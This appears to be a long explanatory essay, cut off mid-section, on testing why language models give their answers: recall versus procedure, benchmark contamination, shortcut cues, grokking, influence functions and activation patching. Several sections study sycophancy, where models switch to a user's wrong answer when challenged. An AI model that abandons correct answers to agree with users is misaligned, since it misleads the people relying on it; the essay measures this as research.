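Suppose a user asks a model whether 27 + 62 is 79, 99 or 89, and adds "I think it's 89". The model correctly outputs "89". At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different results on new questions.

| Explanation | Prediction for new questions |
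|---|---|
| Procedure: the model adds the numbers | Correct on sums it has never encountered, whatever the order of the options or the user's opinion |
| Recall: this sum and its answer were in the training data | Correct on sums from the training data, unreliable on others |
| Cue: the correct option usually came last in training | Correct only when the correct option is last |
| Agreement: the model follows the user | Correct only when the user is right |

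Testing a model on unfamiliar sums would show whether it relies on recall, but not whether it relies on the cue if the correct option still came last. More than one explanation can also apply, since a model might recall that 7 + 2 is 9 and use that fact within a general procedure for adding.

### Changing a familiar task

One way to tell whether a model is following a general procedure or recalling answers is to change a rule of a well-known task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks and four models, including GPT-4. They asked for sums in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, so 27 + 62 is 100. They also asked about a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and about chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

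A model might fail these tasks because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added simpler questions to check for this. In base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. Most results on the altered tasks were better than random guessing, so some of the models' ability carried over.

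The altered tasks may also be harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may recall the melody in its usual key and then convert it. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to the usual base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are more common in computing and so in training text.

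A model that adds correctly in base 10 but fails in base 9 may be recalling its base-10 answers, or it may have a procedure that works only in base 10. Unlike recall, such a procedure would give correct answers to new sums in that base. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell only slowly as the numbers got longer, and they attribute this to memorisation. That is plausible for two-digit sums, but training text is unlikely to include most of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 may have had a base-10 procedure instead.

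### Problems the model has already seen

The second way to check for recall is to look for signs that the test was in the model's training data, a problem called *contamination*. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, so training data may include them.

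OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of this benchmark. For each problem, GPT-5 questioned three other models over 15 turns to find out what they could recall. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact pattern the fix used to check usernames, with the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Every model tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which shows that it had seen those problems in training. The paper does not report what share of the benchmark each model had seen.

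The best evidence that a model solved a problem through recall comes from problems whose tests require something the description never mentions. Being able to recite a fix doesn't show that the model relied on recall to solve the problem. One problem could be solved only by adding a setting called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 solved it, and mentioned in its written reasoning that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. It would be unlikely to come up with the right name through programming skill alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

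Such problems also make failures hard to interpret. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. A competent programmer could fail these flawed problems, and a model could pass them by remembering the original fix. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

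In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiarity with the code raises scores. They disguised each project by rewording the problem, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, without changing what the program did.

| Model and problems | Solved, original | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
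| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 problems newer than the model | 17.27% | 17.27% |

Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the problem had little or no effect. But names also help programmers who have never seen the code. Renaming could turn `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, which no longer suggests a database query. Some of the decline may therefore come from losing useful information rather than familiar cues.

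The newer problems help to separate these explanations, because GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen their fixes in training. It solved 19 of the 110 both with and without the disguise, which suggests that uninformative names were not the main cause of the decline on SWE-bench Verified. The sample is too small to be sure, since a proportionally equal decline would have lowered the count only to 14 or 15.

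All the models still solved many disguised problems, so recall of familiar code can't fully explain their scores. In one case, an unnamed model submitted the same fix for the original and disguised code, but it took 37 actions on the original and 217 on the disguised version because familiarity with the original had spared it a long search.

### Freshly generated problems

Researchers can also avoid stored answers by writing a program that generates new problems. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines the difficulties with this approach in a case study of CLADDER, which generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which variables affect which others, gives some probabilities, and asks whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely. Recent models that reason before answering score above 90%.

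The questions are new, but they follow patterns that a model could learn from older examples. Many questions about treatments give the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it. Comparing those two numbers, and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease", almost always gives the right answer. This comparison is sound if nothing else affects both the treatment and the outcome, but can otherwise fail. In another type of question, the answer is always "no" when the question is whether one thing affects another, and "yes" when it is whether one thing does *not* affect another.

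To test how well such patterns alone could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees. Using only surface features, such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and the presence of certain words, it was right 87% of the time. They also fine-tuned four open language models that had started at 52% to 64% accuracy, and all four exceeded 94% with 16,000 examples.

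They then removed information from the questions given to leading models. Deleting the description of what affects what, which a formal solution needs, lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, yet the models were still right 11 to 21 points more often than chance. But in one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

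Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data online. They could not check this, because the models' developers don't publish their training data, and some of the evidence has other explanations. For example, a sensible reasoner can often guess well when a number is missing. If 90% of patients recover without a drug and the recovery rate with it is unknown, "the drug doesn't help" is a good guess.

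Some of the models' errors also fit the conclusion poorly. On one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". A model that had learned the generator's patterns should find these questions the easiest. The random forest got all of them right, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% right, even with reasoning. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81% to 95%, which suggests that at least some answers came from working through the problem.

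The strongest evidence comes from CounterBench, another benchmark with similar questions. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, no better than guessing. If they had a general procedure for causal reasoning, it should have worked there too. But the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%, so the two benchmarks share patterns that the language models did not use. Oddly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly. The requirement to answer in one word, or some feature of the benchmark, may have masked differences between them.

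The case study shows that a model can't answer new questions by recalling particular answers, but it can still rely on cues. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping generators private or, failing that, comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data.

### Likely answers are easier to produce

A model can also combine a procedure with expectations about what text usually looks like. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this with tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer. One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The decoding rule works equally well whatever the message is.

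GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it produced "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". GPT-4 also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

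McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given the input is proportional to

P(input given output) × P(output).

If a model applied the cipher perfectly, only one output would fit the input, and its frequency in text would make no difference. But suppose the model's decoding is uncertain, so that the correct word fits nine times as well as a wrong one, while the wrong word is 20 times as common in text. The odds are then 9 to 20, and the correct word gets a probability of only 31%. The researchers claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

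GPT-4 needed some procedure beyond recalling text to decode even 13% of the unlikely messages, because they were shuffled sentences that almost certainly never appeared in training. Where that procedure fell short, it relied on expectations about text, although these are irrelevant to applying a cipher.

The models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones that were just as simple. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

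Training a model to reason reduces these effects but may not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

The difference between common and rare tasks was much smaller. For example, o1-preview was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words. But it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, so the rarer task still seemed harder. It was also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when all the words started with the same letter. These results come from a model released in September 2024, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

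### A procedure worked out in full

So far the evidence for a general procedure has come from a model's answers, but in a few small networks researchers have worked out the procedure itself. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113).

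The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, as you would expect if it were only recalling answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations:

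1. It turns each number into an angle. If one full turn is divided into 113 steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees.
2. It adds the angles. The total is 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees.
3. It compares the total with the angle for every possible answer. The angle for 37 is 117.9 degrees, so 37 gets the highest score.

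The wrap-around at 113 requires no extra step, because a full turn returns to the starting point.

The network doesn't store the angles directly. It represents each number *n* by cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*), where *w* is the size of one step, and combines them using standard identities from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

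For each possible answer *c*, it then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This has its maximum value, 1, when *c* is correct.

With steps of 3.19 degrees, the answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 37. The network avoids such near ties by using five step sizes at once, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic step. All five give the correct answer a score of 1. They give an answer that is wrong by one scores of 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and its neighbour about −2.

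Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network actually does the sum this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers. Removing the five step sizes (the researchers call them frequencies) from the network's calculations reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

This account explains the network's success by its competence. It identifies what the network computes, shows why the result is 37 and not 38, and predicts correct answers for pairs outside the training data. It also shows the limits of that competence, because these angles would give wrong answers on a clock with 100 positions.

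The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the general rotation procedure while the memorised answers were still there. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only near the end, as weight decay, a part of training that keeps weights small, removed the memorised answers. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), those answers had acted as noise that interfered with the general procedure. Testing only the training pairs would have shown perfect accuracy throughout and missed the change.

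*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar use of trigonometry in a network that adds numbers shown as images. But other networks can reach the same answers in different ways. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, can use a procedure that doesn't depend on trigonometric identities. So if a network answered every possible question correctly, we would know that it has some general procedure, but not which one. Nobody has described in comparable detail how a large language model solves a programming problem.

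### When recall is the right explanation

Many facts can be given reliably only by recall. No procedure derives the capital of Australia from the country's name, for example. The tasks in *Embers of Autoregression* include giving the birth dates of public figures, such as 23 August 1988 for the basketball player Jeremy Lin. If a model gave the right date for someone it had no information about, luck or a cue would explain the answer, and we should trust its next answer less than if it had recalled the date.

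An answer that a model recalls from training can also depend on the truth. Reliable sources name Canberra as Australia's capital because it is the capital, and a model trained on them names it for that reason. If the government had chosen another city, the sources and the model's answer would probably have been different. This connection ends when training does, so if a country later moves its capital, the model will need new information to answer correctly.

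Recalling a fact is still different from recalling a sentence. A model that has learned the fact should be able to answer "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" and use the answer in further reasoning, such as working out which country's parliament meets in Canberra. A model that can only complete "The capital of Australia is" has learned much less. Rewording the prompt is therefore a useful test, even when inventing new facts would not be.

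Skilled work combines recall with procedures. People who multiply large numbers on paper usually recall that 7 × 8 is 56 and use a procedure for the rest. An experienced programmer remembers where things are in a familiar codebase, which helps with new problems there. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy", and that methods specific to one task aren't necessarily bad when the task is familiar.

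A model that remembers the fix for a known fault can be useful to anyone who has that fault, but a remembered fix is very weak evidence of how well the model will fix faults that nobody has fixed before. This is a problem because developers quote scores on SWE-bench Verified as evidence of that ability.

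## Testing a cause by changing inputs or training data

A *counterfactual pair* is two prompts that differ only in the feature under test. Chen and colleagues used one when they gave a model the same programming problem with the original code and then with disguised code. If the outputs differ, the feature is an input cause.

One pair of prompts is weak evidence, because a model's outputs vary between runs and any single question may be unusual. So researchers use many pairs and run each prompt several times. For each question, they calculate the share of runs that give a particular output when the prompt has the feature, then subtract the share when it doesn't. The mean of these differences is the *average effect*.

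Suppose researchers add a user's wrong opinion to 100 questions, and wrong answers become 12 percentage points more common on average. If the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√100, or 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. Comparing each question with itself keeps differences in difficulty between questions from adding to the uncertainty. But the average can hide opposite effects. A rise of 42 points on half the questions and a fall of 18 on the other half would give the same mean and standard deviation.

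Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, ran each prompt 20 times to measure how often models give way to a user's objection. If a model gives way in 20% of runs, its most probable response is to keep its answer, so a researcher who removed the randomness and ran the prompt once would see no effect.

Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that a feature has little or no effect. They decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. A confidence interval that includes zero is not enough, because an interval from −20 to 25 points, for example, is also compatible with a large effect.

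### Necessity and sufficiency

An average effect doesn't show how often the model would have given the same answer without the feature. Two other quantities address this. The *probability of necessity* is the share of cases with both the feature and the output where the output would not have occurred without the feature. The *probability of sufficiency* is the share of cases with neither where adding the feature would have produced the output.

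*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) illustrates the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency with the numbers from 1 to 400. The feature is divisibility by 3, and the output is divisibility by 6. A number is divisible by 6 if and only if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. None of the 66 numbers divisible by 6 would still be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3, so the probability of necessity is 1. Another 267 numbers are not divisible by 3. If they were, and nothing else about them changed, the 134 even ones would be divisible by 6, so the probability of sufficiency is 134/267, or about 0.50.

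In an experiment, the researcher decides which prompts have the feature. If the output occurs with probability *p*₁ with the feature and *p*₀ without it, González and Nori's formulas simplify to

necessity = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

sufficiency = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

These assume that the feature never prevents an output that would otherwise have occurred. If it sometimes does, the formulas give minimum values.

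Necessity is more useful for explaining past errors, and sufficiency for predicting how often adding the feature will cause errors on prompts the model now handles correctly. If a feature raises the error rate from 1% to 2%, it was necessary for half of the errors that occur with it, but it is sufficient to cause an error on only about 1% of the prompts the model would otherwise handle correctly.

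### A worked diagnosis

The following figures are invented. A researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia in four ways, with 200 runs of each.

| Prompt | Share answering "Sydney" |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | 10% |
| Neutral question, with "I don't know" allowed and errors penalised | 4% |
| A third party mentions Sydney ("My neighbour was talking about Sydney") | 20% |
| The user believes it is Sydney ("I think it's Sydney") | 55% |

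The mention raises the share of "Sydney" answers by 10 points, from 10% to 20%, and the user's belief adds another 35 points, bringing it to 55%. The new instructions cut the share on the neutral question from 10% to 4%, so the researcher can attribute those 6 points to guessing. Association between the two names might explain the remaining 4 points, but none of these prompts tests that.

With 200 runs per prompt, the 95% confidence intervals are about 35 ± 9 for the belief, 10 ± 7 for the mention and 6 ± 5 for guessing. These intervals cover only the randomness between runs of these four prompts. The researcher would need more pairs to learn whether the model treats other questions or wordings the same way.

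In every 100 runs with the user's belief, 55 give "Sydney", while the mention alone would have produced that answer in about 20. The belief was therefore necessary for at least 35 of the 55 "Sydney" answers, or 64%. It was sufficient in at least 35 of the 80 runs that would not have given "Sydney" with the mention alone, or 44%. These figures describe the answers as a group, because we can't tell which individual answers depended on the belief.

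Some of the 35 points may also come from the claim itself rather than from who made it, because the neighbour only talked about Sydney, while the user made a claim about the capital. A prompt with "My neighbour thinks it's Sydney" would separate the two effects. Shapira and colleagues made this kind of comparison. They had another model choose the most plausible wrong answer for each question, because an absurd suggestion might have had no effect, whoever made it. Whether the resulting shift counts as sycophancy depends on how much evidence the user's statement provides.

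### When causes interact

The 6-point figure for guessing applies only to the neutral question. Suppose the researcher also tries the new instructions when the user believes the answer is Sydney, and 25% of runs give "Sydney" (also an invented figure).

| | Original instructions | "I don't know" allowed, errors penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 10% | 4% |
| User believes it is Sydney | 55% | 25% |

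The lowest and highest figures differ by 51 points, which can be divided between the two changes in two ways. Starting from 4%, adding the belief first raises the figure by 21 points, and then restoring the original instructions raises it by another 30. In the other order, restoring the instructions raises it by 6 points and adding the belief raises it by another 45.

Both divisions are valid. The belief has a larger effect under the original instructions, and the extra 24 points occur only when both causes are present. SHAP would average the two orders, as it did with the taxi fare, and assign 33 points to the belief and 18 to the instructions. Averaging is reasonable, but a developer deciding what to change would learn more from all four percentages.

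The model guesses less when the prompt permits abstention and penalises errors, so the scoring described in the prompt affects whether it guesses. This effect also doesn't show how the model learned to guess. Developers might have trained it with grading that rewarded guessing, or it might have learned from ordinary text that people usually answer questions, and in either case it could follow the new instructions. Conversely, if the instructions had made no difference, training that rewarded guessing could still be the cause, because it might have made the habit too strong for the instructions to change.

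### Finding and testing patterns automatically

In the Sydney example, the researcher already suspected that the user's opinion was a cause. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, describes an automated procedure for finding possible causes as well as testing them. The main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

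1. GPT-4o receives batches of training examples without their correct answers and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each program matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
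3. Statistical tests look for patterns that predict an answer in one part of the data and again in a part held back. The procedure keeps the ten that score best on strength, frequency and precision.
4. A screening test uses examples where a pattern is present but the answer it predicts is wrong. If the classifier still gives that answer unusually often, the pattern goes on to the final step.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer. If the classifier's probability for the predicted answer drops by more than 3 points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the procedure counts the pattern as a cause.

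All ten patterns passed the screening test, and the final step confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table lists five of the ten. An odds ratio of 2.86 means that the odds that the predicted answer is correct are 2.86 times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Predicted answer | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
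| The second is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second has a negative word | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always" or similar in the first, "never" or similar in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last row has the strongest correlation in the data, and the researchers treat it as an example of one the models don't use. But its estimated effect on BERT is almost as large as that of negative words. The test for negative words had 421 edited examples, while this one had 27, too few to reliably detect an effect of that size, so it remains unclear whether BERT uses the pattern.

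For film reviews, the procedure confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, although words such as "excellent" strongly predicted a positive review. The classifier may still use such words. The edits had to keep the review positive, so other praise probably remained, and a classifier that relied on praise in general would give the same answer before and after the edit.

In a third experiment, on classifying online comments as toxic, removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. The procedure treats both patterns as spurious, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

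### Edits that change more than intended

A reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs from *UNMASK* and judged that the edit might have changed the correct answer in five of them, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". If 10% of all the edits turned a contradiction into something else, a perfect classifier's probability for "contradicts" would fall by up to 10 points on average, which is more than the measured effect of negative words.

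There is evidence against this explanation for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT. Both models received the same edited examples, but RoBERTa's probabilities hardly changed. If the edits had often changed the correct answer, RoBERTa should have responded too. This reasoning doesn't apply to negative words, because both models responded to those edits.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem in SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues in which a user challenges a model's answers. On the mathematical questions, SycEval counted 61.75% of cases as sycophantic when the challenge came before the model had answered and 56.52% when it came afterwards. But the comparison changed both the timing and whether the user named an answer. A challenge that comes first has to name one ("I think the answer is X") because the model has not yet given an answer to dispute. At the two weakest of SycEval's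 four levels of challenge, the later challenge was only "I think you are wrong are you sure?"

Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, a later challenge that names an answer. Across five combinations of model and task, naming an answer made models 14 to 49 points more likely to give it. When both challenges named an answer, the earlier one had less effect than the later one in three of the five combinations, by 14 to 33 points. They used small open models and SycEval used commercial ones, so the effects may differ in size, but the flaw in the comparison applies to any model.

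Even a format instruction can affect how often a model gives in when a user challenges its answer. Moving "answer with the letter only" from the user's challenge to the original question made one small model give in 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. The two instructions also differed slightly in wording, so their position may not explain all of the change.

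An edit can also make text so unnatural that the model responds to its oddness. If deleting a word leaves a sentence unlike anything in training, the model may make an error unrelated to the word's meaning. This may have happened when Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from "hard-working". Researchers can check for this with a placebo edit, which changes the text about as much but leaves the feature being tested alone. When Gupta and colleagues tested format instructions, their placebo edit added a sentence of similar length that gave no instruction.

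### Changing the training data

To test whether something in the training data caused a model's behaviour, researchers have to retrain the model with that data altered. Nagarajan and colleagues did this with a simple classifier for handwritten digits. They added a feature, such as a background colour, and varied how often it indicated the correct class, from 50% of the training examples (no correlation) to 100%. In the test images it always indicated the wrong class. Accuracy on those images fell steadily as the correlation in training grew. Since only the correlation changed, this is good evidence that it caused the errors.

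Natural text is harder to alter so precisely. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that seemed relevant to a particular ability. One test used words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, so a model should give "I'm not playing anymore" a higher probability than "I'm playing anymore". A model trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text did so for 86% of the pairs. When the sentences containing the construction were left out of training, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

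Removing facts appeared to matter much less. The researchers took the facts that a model trained on Wikipedia had learned and deleted every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly uncommon. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered adequately fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

That small drop is the net result of larger changes. The original model answered about 660 of these 3,221 facts correctly, and the retrained one got 261 of those wrong, so it must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest a reason for some of the gains. The test offers a list of possible answers, and a model trained without the text about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it can choose Prague instead. Random differences between training runs may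 explain other gains and losses, because the researchers trained each version only once. Training the original model again on the same data in a different order would have shown how many answers change by chance.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Testing training examples one at a time by retraining takes too much compute. In one check for *LoRIF* (2026), measuring the separate effects of 50 examples took 2,550 training runs, even though the training set had only 1,024 short passages. Each comparison needed 50 random starting points to reduce noise.

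*Influence functions* estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. For a training example *z* and a test example *q*, the influence is

∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L* is the loss, and its gradient ∇*L* lists how much the loss on an example would change with a small increase in each weight. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying the gradient for *z* by the inverse of *H* estimates how the weights would move if *z* counted for less in training. Combining the result with the gradient for *q* estimates how that movement would affect the loss on *q*. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on *q* if *z* were left out.

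Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and the loss on a number *z* is ½(θ − *z*)². Training on 100 numbers sets θ to their average, which is 3. One of the numbers is 102, and the test example is 5.

- The gradient for 102 is 3 − 102 = −99.
- The gradient for 5 is 3 − 5 = −2.
- The curvature is 1, so the influence is −2 × −99 = 198.
- The predicted rise in the loss on 5 is 198/100 = 1.98.

If we remove 102, the average falls to 2 and the loss on 5 rises by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5. The estimate is too low because the formula calculates the effect of giving an example very slightly less weight, then extends that effect in a straight line to complete removal.

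Large networks add other sources of error. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The Hessian is also far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations. With these, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million.

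*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. Sindlinger and colleagues got more mixed results. They chose test examples that a model got right with the full data and wrong after retraining without the relevant sentences, then checked how many of the ten sentences estimated to be most influential for each example came from the removed set. In the largest model trained on general text, the share reached 86% for one grammatical construction but only 30% for another. For facts it was at most 35%, and 26% in the Wikipedia model. Of the three approximations they tried, the one that ignored curvature was consistently the worst.

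An ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences every time for the construction where influence functions found them 30% of the time, but it did worse than the best influence functions on facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that other comparisons also conflict, with keyword search beating gradient-based methods in some benchmarks and losing to them in others.

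These tests assume that the relevant sentences are the ones that influenced the model, which may be false. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France might still make "Paris" a more probable answer to a question about capitals, and so help cause the answer without supporting it.

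A direct way to check influence scores is to remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) did this with the top 20, 50 and 100 examples, but for only four test passages. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data. For now, influence functions are better for choosing which data to test by retraining than for showing what caused an output.

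### When either of two causes would be enough

Removing a cause has little effect if another would produce the same output. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and it is common in training data. Thousands of sentences may identify Canberra as the capital of Australia, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing, though removing them all might change the model's answer. Estimating the effect of one example at a time would make each seem unimportant, so researchers need to remove groups of examples.

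The same thing happens with prompts. Suppose a prompt contains both the user's belief that the capital is Sydney and a forged encyclopedia entry that agrees. In another invented example, the model answers "Sydney" in 10% of runs with neither, 90% with either one alone, and 92% with both. Removing the user's belief from the prompt with both lowers the share by only 2 points, so the belief's probability of necessity there is about 2%. But adding the belief to the prompt with neither raises the share from 10% to 90%, so its probability of sufficiency there is 89%.

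Testing all four combinations reveals the overlap, and so does removing several features together. *UNMASK* includes edits that removed more than one pattern at once. On the toxic comments, all ten patterns passed when edits could remove them together, but removing interjections alone had no clear effect on BERT. The effect of a joint edit can't be credited to any single pattern, though.

Testing all four combinations shows that the belief and the forged entry could each have produced "Sydney", but not which of them did when both were present. The model might have used only the entry, just as Suzy's rock broke the window before Billy's arrived. The outputs could be identical either way, so finding out requires evidence from inside the network.

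## Tracing a cause inside the model

Researchers need access to a model's weights to look inside it and see which of two possible causes produced an answer, so they mostly work with small open models.

For each token in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers. The model computes the next token from the residual stream of the last one. A user's opinion can therefore affect the first word of a reply only if information about it reaches the prompt's last token.

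### Information that a network contains but does not use

The simplest way to look for information in a model's activations is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something about the prompt from them. If a probe can predict which city the user named, the activations contain that information, but it may not affect the output. For example, a toy network might store the user's opinion in two values, *a* and *b*, and compute its score for "Sydney" as 2*a* + 0*b*. A probe could recover the opinion perfectly from *b*, yet changing *b* would never change the answer.

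To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. They have three main ways of doing this.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Predicts a feature of the prompt from activations | The activations contain the information | Whether the network uses it |
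| Ablation | Removes a component's output, for example by setting it to zero | The behaviour depends on the component | Which of the component's functions mattered |
| Activation patching | Replaces a component's output with its output from another run | The difference between the two outputs affects the answer | Which difference between the prompts was responsible |
| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to the activations | The direction can change the answer | Whether the model normally uses that direction |

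Steering is the easiest of the three interventions to overinterpret, because it can change a model's output without showing how the model normally produces that output.

### A worked example of patching

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a question alone (the clean run) and on the same question with a user's wrong opinion (the altered run). The model gives each possible token a score, or *logit*, which it then converts to a probability. In the clean run, the right answer scores 3 more than the wrong one. In the altered run it scores 1 less, so the gap is −1. The researcher repeats the altered run with one attention head's output copied from the clean run, and the gap becomes 2. The head therefore restores

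(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4, or 75%

of the effect.

This percentage depends on the unit of measurement. If there are only two possible answers, gaps of 3, −1 and 2 give the right answer probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88%, so the same patch restores about 90% of the effect when it is measured in probability. The percentages for different heads also don't have to add up to 100%, because if the opinion passes through one head and then another, patching either could restore most of the gap.

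The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, copying the head's output from the altered run into the clean run. Suppose this lowers the gap only from 3 to 2, a quarter of the opinion's full effect. Then the head's signal is necessary for most of the effect but not sufficient to produce it, perhaps because a second head also has to carry the opinion.

### The heads that carry an opinion

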